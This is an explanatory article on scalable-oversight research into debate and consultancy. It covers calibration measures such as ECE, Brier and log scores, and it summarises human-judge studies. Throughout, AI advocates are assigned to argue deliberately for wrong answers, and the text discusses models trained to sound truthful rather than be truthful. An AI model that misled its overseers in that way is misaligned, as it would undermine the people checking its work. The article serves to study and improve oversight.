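# Judge confidence and calibration in AI debate and consultancy experiments

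## Judges, advocates and the measures of confidence

Debate and consultancy experiments test whether a judge, either a person or a language model, can find the right answer to a question by listening to advocates who know more than the judge and may be arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers. In a consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. The judge then chooses an answer and, in many of these experiments, states their confidence in it as a number. Researchers can compare that number with how often answers given with the same confidence are correct.

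### Why researchers stage these arguments

The motive for these experiments comes from the way companies train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the predictions serve as the reward in further training. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will teach a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. To avoid this, researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for methods that keep human supervision accurate on questions the supervisors could not settle alone.

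Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a remedy. In their zero-sum game, two copies of an AI system each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The proposal rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, and training systems to win debates would make them honest. They treat the claim as an empirical matter, which might hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

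Irving and colleagues give an example of how a weak judge could settle a question far beyond its own ability. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit, too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which commits her to a figure for each half. If her total is false, at least one of those figures is false too, and Bob names the half where she is lying. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and so on, until the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem about idealised players. A judge with modest computing time who watches perfect play can decide any problem in the class PSPACE (problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes), whereas a judge who checks answers directly can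 decide only problems in the smaller class NP. They offer the theorem as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly.

The 2018 proposal was about training. Most experiments since then have tested the narrower question of whether judges pick the right answer more often after hearing a debate between existing advocates, human or machine, than with some other kind of help, usually consultancy.

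### One session of each

Michael and colleagues used a hidden-text task, in which the judge answers a question about a passage that only the advocates can read. The passage is a science-fiction story, so the judge cannot rely on general knowledge. Each question has two answers, one correct and one chosen to be tempting, and the experimenters randomly assign one to each debater.

The judge first reads the question and both answers and states a starting probability for each. The two debaters then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. In each later round, the judge comments or asks questions and updates the probabilities, then debater A replies, then debater B. A debater may write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of word-for-word quotations from the story, which the interface highlights so the judge knows they are real. The judge sees neither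 new speech until both debaters have finished, because a slow reply might give away who is lying. At each turn, the judge either accepts a small penalty for another round or ends the debate, which makes the current probabilities the verdict.

A consultancy session runs like a debate but has only one advocate, the consultant, who is equally likely to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. The consultant's character limits are twice a debater's, so each round contains as much argument as a round of debate. The judge knows that the consultant may be lying and has to find the truth by questioning, with no opponent to help.

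Experimenters deliberately assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. This fits Michael and colleagues' description of consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert tries to convince one person. The equal split also keeps the comparison with debate fair. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed would score 90% without supervising anything, but with the split that judge scores 50%, the same as guessing. Some experimenters choose the consultant's side at random for each session. Others, including Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, run every question twice, once with the consultant on each side.

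The session above is interactive because the judge speaks during it. In the static form, the judge only reads a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues ran both forms with human judges. In their static consultancy, a language model played the judge in the conversation, and a human who had not taken part then read the transcript and decided. Debates also differ in whether the advocates write each round simultaneously or in turn. If they write in turn, the second can respond to what the first has just said.

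Other variants change who picks the answer. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose which side to defend. The judge then states how likely that side is to be correct, and this number is the consultant's reward in training. Roger argued that if true answers are easier to defend convincingly than false ones, even a scheming system gets the highest reward by defending the truth. A commenter on the post objected that this may fail when the judge hears only one side, because a non-expert could find an argument that a number is irrational convincing on its own, and an argument that it is rational equally convincing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, built open consultancy from ordinary sessions by keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model gives when asked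 directly. They built open debate the same way, so that one debater defends its own preferred answer and the opponent must defend the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a proposer who writes and defends a solution and a critic who is free to agree with it.

Double consultancy shows the judge both cases, as debate does, but without rebuttals. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave the judge cases for opposing answers, written by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Any difference in results between this and debate comes from the rebuttals. They also used an "ensembled" version, in which the judge scores the two cases separately and the experimenters average the scores.

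### What the judge's number means

When there are two answers, stated confidence in the chosen answer runs from 50% to 100%, because a judge who has no idea should say 50% and a judge who thinks an answer is less likely than that should choose the other one. Some experiments instead record the probability of a particular answer, on a scale such as 5% to 95%, which Khan and colleagues used. These probabilities can be converted to confidence in the chosen answer, since a judge who gives answer A 30% has chosen answer B with 70% confidence.

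Other scales are harder to convert to probabilities. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked judges for a true-or-false verdict and a separate confidence rating from 0 to 100. It is not obvious whether a pure guess should get 50 or 0 on such a scale. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a seven-point scale. A rating of five out of seven can show that a judge is surer of one verdict than of another, but it is not a probability, so it does not imply what share of verdicts rated five should be right. With language models, researchers must also choose between the number the model writes down and the probability it internally assigns to each answer.

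Ten invented judgments will do for all the measures below. A judge has decided ten two-answer questions, using three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 60% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The judge is right seven times out of ten, and the average confidence is 76%.

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge is right on 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence and 70% of those given at 70%. A judge is overconfident when confidence is higher than the share right, and underconfident when it is lower. This judge is overconfident at 90% and 60% and slightly underconfident at 70%. Over all ten judgments, the judge's average confidence is 6 percentage points too high.

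A reliability curve plots the same comparison, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The curve here has three points: 75% correct at 90% confidence, 75% correct at 70%, and 50% correct at 60%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. The analyst sorts the judgments into bins by confidence, commonly ten points wide, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

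ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of judgments in bin b and N is the total. For the ten judgments this gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10. The vertical bars stop underconfidence in one bin from cancelling overconfidence in another, but errors within a bin still cancel. If the analyst had used one wide bin for everything below 75%, it would have held the 60% and 70% judgments, with an average confidence of 66.7% and four right out of six, which is also 66.7%. The gap in that bin would be zero, and the ECE for the same ten judgments would drop to 0.06.

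### Scoring each judgment

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so that lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − o_i)²

The confidence in judgment i is c_i, written as a fraction, and o_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten judgments add up to 2.12, for a score of 0.212. A judge who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Papers on models that choose among several labels often use a multiclass version, which usually sums the squared errors over every label. With two labels, the score is exactly twice as large, here 0.424, so readers need to know which version a paper uses before comparing scores.

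The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, averaged over the judgments, and higher is better:

Log score = (1/N) × Σ log₂(p_i)

If the judge chose correctly, p_i is the stated confidence; otherwise it is one minus the stated confidence. The logarithm averages −0.91 over the ten judgments, against −1 for a judge who always says 50%. The wrong answer given at 90% confidence accounts for more than a third of the total. If the judge had said 99% instead, that answer's Brier contribution would have risen only from 0.81 to 0.98, but its logarithm would have fallen from −3.3 to −6.6. At 100% the logarithm would have been minus infinity, which may be one reason to cap the scale, as Khan and colleagues did.

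Both scores are "proper", meaning a judge gets the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If a judge thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct, saying 70% gives an expected log score of −0.88. Saying 90% gives −1.10, which is worse than the −1 for saying 50%. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by this rule and subtracted 0.05 for every extra round, so continuing was worthwhile only if the judge expected the next round to be informative enough to offset the penalty.

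### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is how well confidence separates a judge's right answers from the wrong ones. One measure of it is the type-2 AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half:

Type-2 AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

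"Type-2" means that the measure concerns the judge's verdicts on their own answers. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The ten judgments contain seven right and three wrong answers, which form 21 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in nine pairs and ties in seven. Counting each tie as half gives 12.5 out of 21, or 0.60.

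Selective accuracy puts the same ability to work. The analyst sets a threshold, discards every judgment below it, and reports the accuracy on the rest, along with the coverage:

Selective accuracy = right answers kept / judgments kept

Coverage = judgments kept / all judgments

With no threshold, the judge has 70% accuracy at 100% coverage. A threshold of 70% keeps eight judgments, six of them right, for 75% accuracy at 80% coverage. Raising the threshold to 90% keeps four, three of them right, so accuracy stays at 75% while this judge's coverage halves to 40%.

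A judge can have good calibration or good discrimination without the other. A judge who says 70% every time and is right on seven questions out of ten is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A judge who says 95% on the seven questions they get right and 85% on the three they get wrong is badly overconfident, since none of the answers given 85% are right, but a threshold of 90% would remove every error.

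| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Log score | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judgments above | 0.10 | 0.212 | −0.91 | 0.60 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.210 | −0.88 | 0.50 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.29 | 0.219 | −0.87 | 1.00 |

All three judges are right seven times out of ten, and their Brier scores are nearly the same because the Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination, though it can be split algebraically into its parts. None of these figures is enough on its own to describe a judge. Anyone with a record of the third judge's past answers could learn to read 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong", but relabelling can't help with the second judge, who never made that distinction.

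### What the number is for

The simplest use of confidence is to decide when to abstain. An overseer accepts the verdicts that the judge is sure of and sends the rest to someone better informed, or leaves them open. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar arrangement with two AI judges, in which a stronger model takes over whenever a cheaper model's confidence falls below a set threshold. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described a related design in which a debate may end undecided, so that a judge need not rule on arguments too tangled to assess. Abstaining depends on discrimination, because a threshold can catch errors only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It also depends on calibration if the overseer chooses the threshold by treating the judge's confidence as the probability that a verdict is correct.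 An overseer who accepted every 90% verdict from the judge of the ten questions, expecting one error in ten, would get one in four.

A panel can also weight its judges' votes by their confidence. Suppose one judge gives answer A 95%, while two others choose answer B at 55% each. A simple majority picks B, but averaging the three probabilities gives A about 62%, so A wins. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the confident judge knows something or habitually reports high confidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests weighted voting, among other procedures, on panels of judges.

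The judge's confidence matters most in training, where a debater's reward comes from the judge and can be finer-grained than a win or a loss. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded each speech according to the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. Radhakrishnan used the difference between the judge model's logits for the two answers. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and for two answers their difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds. This difference grows steeply near certainty, so a debater receives 0.85 if the judge reaches 70% and 4.6 if the judge reaches 99%. If the judge reports 99% after hearing arguments that justify only 70%, the debater gets more than five times the reward it should, and further training will favour similar arguments.

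## Human judges on questions about a text they cannot read

To check whether judges who say they are 99% sure are right that often, researchers need many verdicts on questions whose answers they already know. Two groups have collected such verdicts from human judges on hidden-text tasks, in which the advocates can read a passage and the judge cannot. In each experiment's main comparison, judges picked the right answer about ten percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence was closer to their accuracy. The two groups got different results for the verdicts judges were surest of. Michael and colleagues found that their judges were overconfident in these, while Khan and colleagues found that theirs were, on the whole, underconfident.

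### QuALITY and the early null results

Both groups took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. When the dataset was built, one set of readers answered each question after 45 seconds with the story, and another set had as much time as they liked. The "hard" questions are those that most of the hurried readers got wrong, because the answers are in the story but are difficult to find quickly.

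An earlier experiment on QuALITY let judges see the story briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in up to 500 characters, with one to three short quotations from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. At different times, each worker saw the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled most hurried readers and that careful readers had named the best decoy. On these, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the quotations, and 72% with the quotations and the arguments, so the quotations helped but the arguments did not. The workers only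 picked an answer, so the experiment has no data on their confidence.

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave each side a rebuttal by having professional writers attack the original arguments. Sixteen judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. Full confidence earned 60 cents for a right answer and lost 60 cents for a wrong one, while abstaining earned 15 cents. Under these bonuses, a judge did best by abstaining when less than 60% sure and choosing full confidence only when about 70% sure or more.

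The judges were more confident than the experimenters expected. In a survey, several said they did not like to appear indecisive, or that they thought the aim was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The experimenters then changed the bonuses so that anyone less than 75% sure could expect to earn more by abstaining. The table gives the judges' answers after they had seen everything, as percentages of all judgments. The last column, which leaves out abstentions, is calculated from the others.

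| Bonuses and material | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%, no arguments | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81% |
| Abstain below 60%, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 78% |
| Abstain below 75%, no arguments | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83% |
| Abstain below 75%, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 83% |

Under the first set of bonuses, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who did not, although the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Under the stricter bonuses, the difference disappeared. Among judges who read arguments, the stricter bonuses reduced right answers by 7.5 points and wrong answers by 7.4 points. The answers they gave up were therefore right only about half the time, although the first bonuses should have led them to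 answer only when at least 60% sure. Practice may explain some of this, since the experimenters ran the two schemes one after the other.

### Debates between people who had read the story

Michael and colleagues suspected that access to the story explained much of this null result, because judges who can skim the story may pay little attention to the arguments. In their own experiment, judges had no time limit but saw only what the advocates wrote and quoted. They used hard questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and that took more than a sentence or two of the story to settle. With almost no other information, judges began 91% of the debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

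Nineteen people served as both advocates and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on the New York University debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. They were unusual judges because most had practice weighing arguments and a third knew what the experiment was meant to test. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, to keep information from leaking between sessions.

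Judges received a log score minus 0.05 for each extra round. This score determined their place on a leaderboard but not their pay, since everyone received the same hourly wage. Before judges committed to a probability, the interface showed what they would score if either answer were correct. The experimenters chose the deduction so that a judge who was 90% confident would gain by continuing even if they expected the next round to raise their confidence by only two percentage points. After each session, the judge learned the right answer and filled in a form explaining what had gone right or wrong. The group also met regularly to review sessions in which the judge had erred.

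One published debate shows how a judge's probabilities can change. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the decoy is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge began at 50% and put 70% on the decoy after the opening statements, because the honest debater's evidence seemed not to mention the weapons. After the second round, the judge put 60% on the correct answer. In the third round, the honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he had taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge then went to 99% and ended the debate. In a consultancy on the same question, with a consultant defending the decoy, the judge did not reach the right answer.

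The experimenters collected 413 sessions under four conditions. The advocates were people in two conditions and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in the other two. The judges were always people.

| Condition | Sessions | Average rounds | Accuracy | ECE of final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | 0.16 |
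| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | 0.17 |

With human advocates, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and they used about two thirds as many rounds. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remains so (p = 0.0487) in a model that allows for differences in judges' skill. The schedule may also have helped debate, because the experimenters did not introduce consultancy until June, when the judges already had months of practice with debates. But the review meetings dealt mostly with consultancies and AI advocates, which gave judges some chance to catch up.

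With GPT-4 as the advocate, debate and consultancy worked about equally well. The model used quotations poorly. In debates, it offered 127 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted was text it had already quoted. Judges also rated it much worse than the humans at answering its opponent's points. GPT-4 consultants were bad at lying, which helped judges.

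### How confidence matched accuracy in those sessions

The ECE column uses only each judge's final probability. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points in human debate and 16 or 17 in the other conditions. Michael and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures, and the ECE for human consultancy comes from 96 verdicts split among several ten-point bins.

The reliability curves use more data than the table because they include the probabilities from every turn, not only the last. The debate about Pashkov contributes a single verdict of 99% to the table, but its earlier, less certain probabilities also enter the curves. In all four conditions, judges were overconfident in the range from 90% to 100%. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

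Counted over all turns, AI debate had the lowest ECE of the four settings even though it did not improve accuracy, largely because its judges stayed undecided. Many of their probabilities lay between 50% and 60%. A judge who has learned nothing and reports 50% will be well calibrated, because the experimenters assigned the answers to the debaters at random and a guess is right about half the time. GPT-4's debates added 0.00 bits of information per round after rounding, compared with 0.09 in human debates.

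When judges of human debates finished with at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time. An overseer who relied on those verdicts would be wrong about one time in eight, although the judges' stated confidence implies at most one error in 20. Judges were right in 84% of all human debates, so accepting only the most confident verdicts improved accuracy little.

Flawed questions may account for part of that shortfall. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the official answer was correct. From those ratings, Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge could match the official answer at most about 92.5% of the time, though they add that the true ceiling may be higher because a debater can often guess which answer the question writer had in mind. If the ceiling is near 92.5%, a judge who understands the story perfectly and reports 99% confidence will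 still look overconfident. However, the confident verdicts probably included fewer of the disputed questions than the rest, and 88% is below even that ceiling.

The experimenters also read all of the human debates in which the judge was wrong, about two dozen, and labelled the causes, sometimes giving a debate more than one label. In 46% of the errors, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other, and in another 8% the judge had switched sides and ended the debate at once. The experimenters suggest requiring judges to wait one more round in both situations. Accuracy also varied greatly between judges. The best two were right in all 36 of their human debates, and everyone in the top half was right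 at least 90% of the time, so most of the errors came from the other half. A pooled reliability curve therefore combines judges whose 95% confidence was justified with others who were overconfident.

### Paid annotators and GPT-4-Turbo

Khan and colleagues used judges with less at stake in the outcome and collected several verdicts on each question. They recruited 30 workers through a company called Pareto at $35 an hour. In the first week, the workers practised on easy questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged hard questions about stories and were not shown the answers. The experimenters then kept 21 workers, dropping those who agreed least with the others and those who wrote poor explanations. They deliberately did not look at accuracy, because a real overseer would have no answer key for choosing judges.

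Judges stated their confidence by dividing 100% between the two answers in five-point steps. The interface did not allow an even split or more than 95% on one answer, so confidence in the chosen answer ranged from 55% to 95%. During training the judges also saw a quadratic score, which is proper, like the log score, and should therefore have rewarded honest probabilities. Many misread it and concluded that they should always be as confident as possible. The experimenters removed the score, told the judges to aim for confidence that matched their accuracy, and paid them to spend an hour or two on a calibration game run by the forecasting site Metaculus. From then on the judges received no feedback on their answers.

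The advocates were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. For each speech the model wrote 16 drafts, and another copy, prompted to act as the judge, picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per round for each debater and 300 for a consultant. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones. Judges saw both protocols in static and interactive versions. The system generated a fresh transcript for every judge, even when two judges had the same question under the same protocol.

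The main test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgments. Judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The advantage of debate was clear in the static version (p = 0.001) and narrower in the interactive one (p = 0.048). Judges who could ask questions during a debate did no better than those who only read it. In a separate test on 24 other questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so the wrong answers were slightly easier to spot than chance, even without the text.

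The experimenters reviewed the 161 wrong verdicts and attributed 67% of the errors in debates to poor quotations chosen by the debater defending the right answer. In 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. In a few cases, the judge's written explanation showed that they had meant to choose the other answer. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the pilot phase, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations, which may be why poor ones led to so many errors.

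Judges had lower Brier scores under debate than under consultancy, partly because they were right more often. The reliability curves, which show calibration more directly, indicate that judges were underconfident under both forms of debate. The experimenters had also run seven pilot experiments with different prompts, word limits and versions of the advocates, and the curves drawn from all 3,315 judgments look much like those from the main test.

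### What a threshold and a vote bought

Confidence proved useful for sorting the verdicts. In static debate, keeping only judgments with at least 75% confidence left 65% of them, and 94% of those were right. Khan and colleagues do not say how often the rejected judgments were right, but the overall accuracy of 88% determines it:

Accuracy of rejected judgments = (0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 ≈ 0.77

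For every 100 static debates, the result looks like this:

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 95% | 65 | 61 | 4 |
| 55% to 70% | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 12 |

Rounding in the published figures could move the 77% accuracy by about two points either way. Nobody in the rejected group had stated more than 70% confidence, so these judges were underconfident by at least about seven points, and probably by more. An overseer who sent all 35 uncertain questions to someone better informed would catch about two thirds of the errors, but would also have 27 correct answers rechecked.

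Neither group reports discrimination, meaning how well confidence separated these judges' right answers from their wrong ones, but the same split gives a rough measure of it. Counting each judgment only as "kept" or "rejected" gives a type-2 AUROC of about 0.68, which is moderate discrimination. The full nine-step scale would probably give a somewhat higher value. Accuracy among the kept judgments was lower for consultancy than for debate at every threshold.

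Each question had between four and eight judgments under each protocol, so the experimenters could also pool them. They tried a simple majority, the most confident judge's answer, a vote weighted by confidence, and a vote weighted by the square of confidence, which gives a 95% judgment about three times the weight of a 55% one. Every method improved accuracy under every protocol. The confidence-weighted votes did best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

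Most of that gain could have come from pooling alone. If six judges are each right 88% of the time and make mistakes independently, a simple majority vote with ties settled by a coin flip is right 98.6% of the time. The vote of six reached up to 98%, so the judges' errors must have been fairly independent, and the confidence weights could have added little. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the vote mainly cancels judges' mistakes or debaters' mistakes. It could do both, since each judge read a different transcript. The sample is also small, at 47 questions, so one question changes accuracy by about two percentage points.

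### Overconfident at the top in one experiment, cautious in the other

Michael and colleagues also found underconfidence in human debates for probabilities below 90%, so the two sets of results disagree only at the top of the scale. Many differences between the experiments could explain this.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 debaters, students and researchers | 21 paid annotators |
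| Advocates | The same people, or GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts |
| End of session | When the judge chooses | After three rounds |
| Highest confidence | Above 95%; 99% in the debate described | 95% |
| Score during the test | Log score, less 0.05 per extra round | None |
| Right answer shown | After every session | In training only |
| Accuracy in debate | 84% (human debaters) | 88% |

The 95% cap on the scale is the most obvious possible explanation, because judges who are right 94% of the time cannot be badly overconfident under it. The cap also helps explain the caution. For their average confidence to match an accuracy of 88%, judges would have had to place most of their answers on the top two or three steps. A judge who spread answers evenly over the nine steps from 55% to 95% would average 75% and look underconfident by 13 points. The ban on 50% pushes confidence up, because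 a judge who is guessing must claim at least 55%.

The cap cannot explain everything, though. In the New York sessions, judges were right on 88% of the verdicts they gave with more than 95% confidence, so they would still have been seven points too confident if the interface had rounded those verdicts down to 95%.

The scoring rules also fail to explain the difference, and if anything should have produced the reverse. Under the log score, a judge who says 99% on verdicts that turn out right 88% of the time loses about 0.28 points more per session than one who says 88%, which is more than the deduction for five extra rounds. Yet the judges who faced this penalty were overconfident, while those who faced none were cautious. The leaderboard may have weakened the penalty's effect by giving judges who wanted to finish first, rather than just earn a good average, a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities.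 The score also left out the time and effort of judging another round, as Michael and colleagues note when they discuss why judges stopped so early.

Surprisingly, the group that received feedback after every session was the more overconfident, but each participant had few mistakes to learn from. The 413 sessions average about 22 per person across four conditions, and each person gave perhaps four or five wrong verdicts. Someone who gave 20 verdicts at 95% confidence and was right 88% of the time would see two or three mistakes instead of the expected one, and could easily blame bad luck. The annotators had the opposite problem. They saw no answers after training, so they could not discover that they were right nearly nine times in ten after a debate, and they had recently been warned against overconfidence in the calibration game.

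The rule for ending a session seems a better explanation than either scores or feedback. In New York the judge decided when to stop, and it is natural to stop when one side has just made a striking point. A judge whose confidence changes from round to round will then tend to stop when it is high, before the other side can reply. The errors fit this account, since a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates came from judges who stopped after one round or right after changing their minds. In the annotators' sessions both debaters always had three rounds, so a judge could not choose to stop when their confidence was high.

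The questions may have contributed too. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader called answerable and unambiguous, and they checked each pair of answers by hand. In the New York sessions, 13% of the errors in human debates involved a question with a false premise or a plainly wrong official answer. Such questions hurt the most confident judges most, since a judge near 50% loses little when the answer key is wrong.

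The advocates are less likely to be the cause. Judges in New York were overconfident at the high end of the scale whether the advocates were people or GPT-4, in both debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues also gave the transcripts their human judges had seen to language models, which were overconfident, so the arguments alone were not enough to make a judge cautious. The stopping rule, the scale and the quality of the questions are more likely reasons, but nobody has yet varied them one at a time with the same judges.

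All of the AI advocates in these experiments were 2023 models. GPT-4 repeated its own quotations, and even GPT-4-Turbo with its 16 drafts often missed the line in the story that would have settled the question. By June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, were running debates with far stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their judges were weaker language models rather than people. The human judges' figures of 94% and 88% come from experiments in which the debaters often failed to use their best evidence. People may be more confident, rightly or wrongly, after hearing debaters that use it.

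## Human judges who already hold an opinion

Judges in the hidden-text experiments mostly started at about 50%, so their final confidence came from the session. People who check AI systems' work will often have an opinion already, and a judge who ends a debate 80% sure may have been 80% sure before it began. To tell these cases apart, two groups of researchers asked judges for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the arguments. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used little-known facts about science and technology. In both experiments, judges' accuracy rose after a debate and fell slightly after a consultancy.

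### What the first answer adds

Asking judges for an answer before the debate or consultancy gives each protocol its own starting point. If judges are right 70% of the time after debates and 60% after consultancies, the debates may have helped, or the debate judges may have known more to begin with. Comparing the judges' first answers shows which explanation is right.

Comparing a judge's first and final answers also sorts the sessions into four kinds, in which the judge keeps a right answer, keeps a wrong one, corrects a mistake or abandons a right answer. A rise in confidence means something different in each. Judges who keep a wrong answer and become surer of it are worse off, even though their accuracy has not changed. Their final answers alone don't show whether they became surer during the session or were just as sure at the start.

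Judges who have already given an answer may defend it, and their confidence may rise simply because they have spent ten more minutes on the question. Neither experiment included a group that answered twice without hearing any arguments, which would have measured both effects. The comparison between debate and consultancy is therefore more reliable than the change within either, because judges answered twice in both.

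### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid participants, and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The experimenters then gave each judge claims related to the survey questions, from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

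The judge marked the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In each of three rounds, they read arguments by OpenAI's GPT-4o and wrote a comment or question. They then judged the claim and rated their confidence again. The experimenters gave GPT-4o both accurate and misleading web pages to cite, so it had sources even when defending a false claim. A session took about 11 minutes.

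| Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 debates | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| 448 consultancies | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

These figures and all the detailed COVID-19 results below come from the first version of the paper, dated June 2025. Judges finished the debates 10.1 points ahead of the consultancies, but they had started 1.8 points ahead, so the sessions account for 8.3 points of the gap.

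The starting points matter more when Rahman and colleagues divide the judges by their views. Comparing final accuracy, they put debate's advantage over consultancy at 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Measured from the judges' starting accuracy, the advantage was 14.4 points for mainstream judges and 2.0 for sceptics. The two groups gained almost the same amount from debate (6.9 and 7.0 points), but in consultancy mainstream judges lost 7.5 points and sceptics gained 5.0. The difference between the groups may be due to chance. In a statistical model that allows for differences between individual judges, the link between a judge's views and the benefit of debate was not significant (p = 0.13).

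Judges' Brier scores were almost equal before the debates and consultancies, both slightly worse than the 0.25 that a judge gets by always saying 50%. The score was a little better than 0.25 after the debates and much worse after the consultancies. Judges were overconfident under both protocols, most of all when they rated their confidence above 80.

Better calibration explains only part of the gap, because judges were also right more often after debates. The scores also treat the ratings as probabilities, which is doubtful. In about 115 of the 896 sessions, the judge's first rating for the chosen answer was about 40 or lower, yet 53% of those answers were right.

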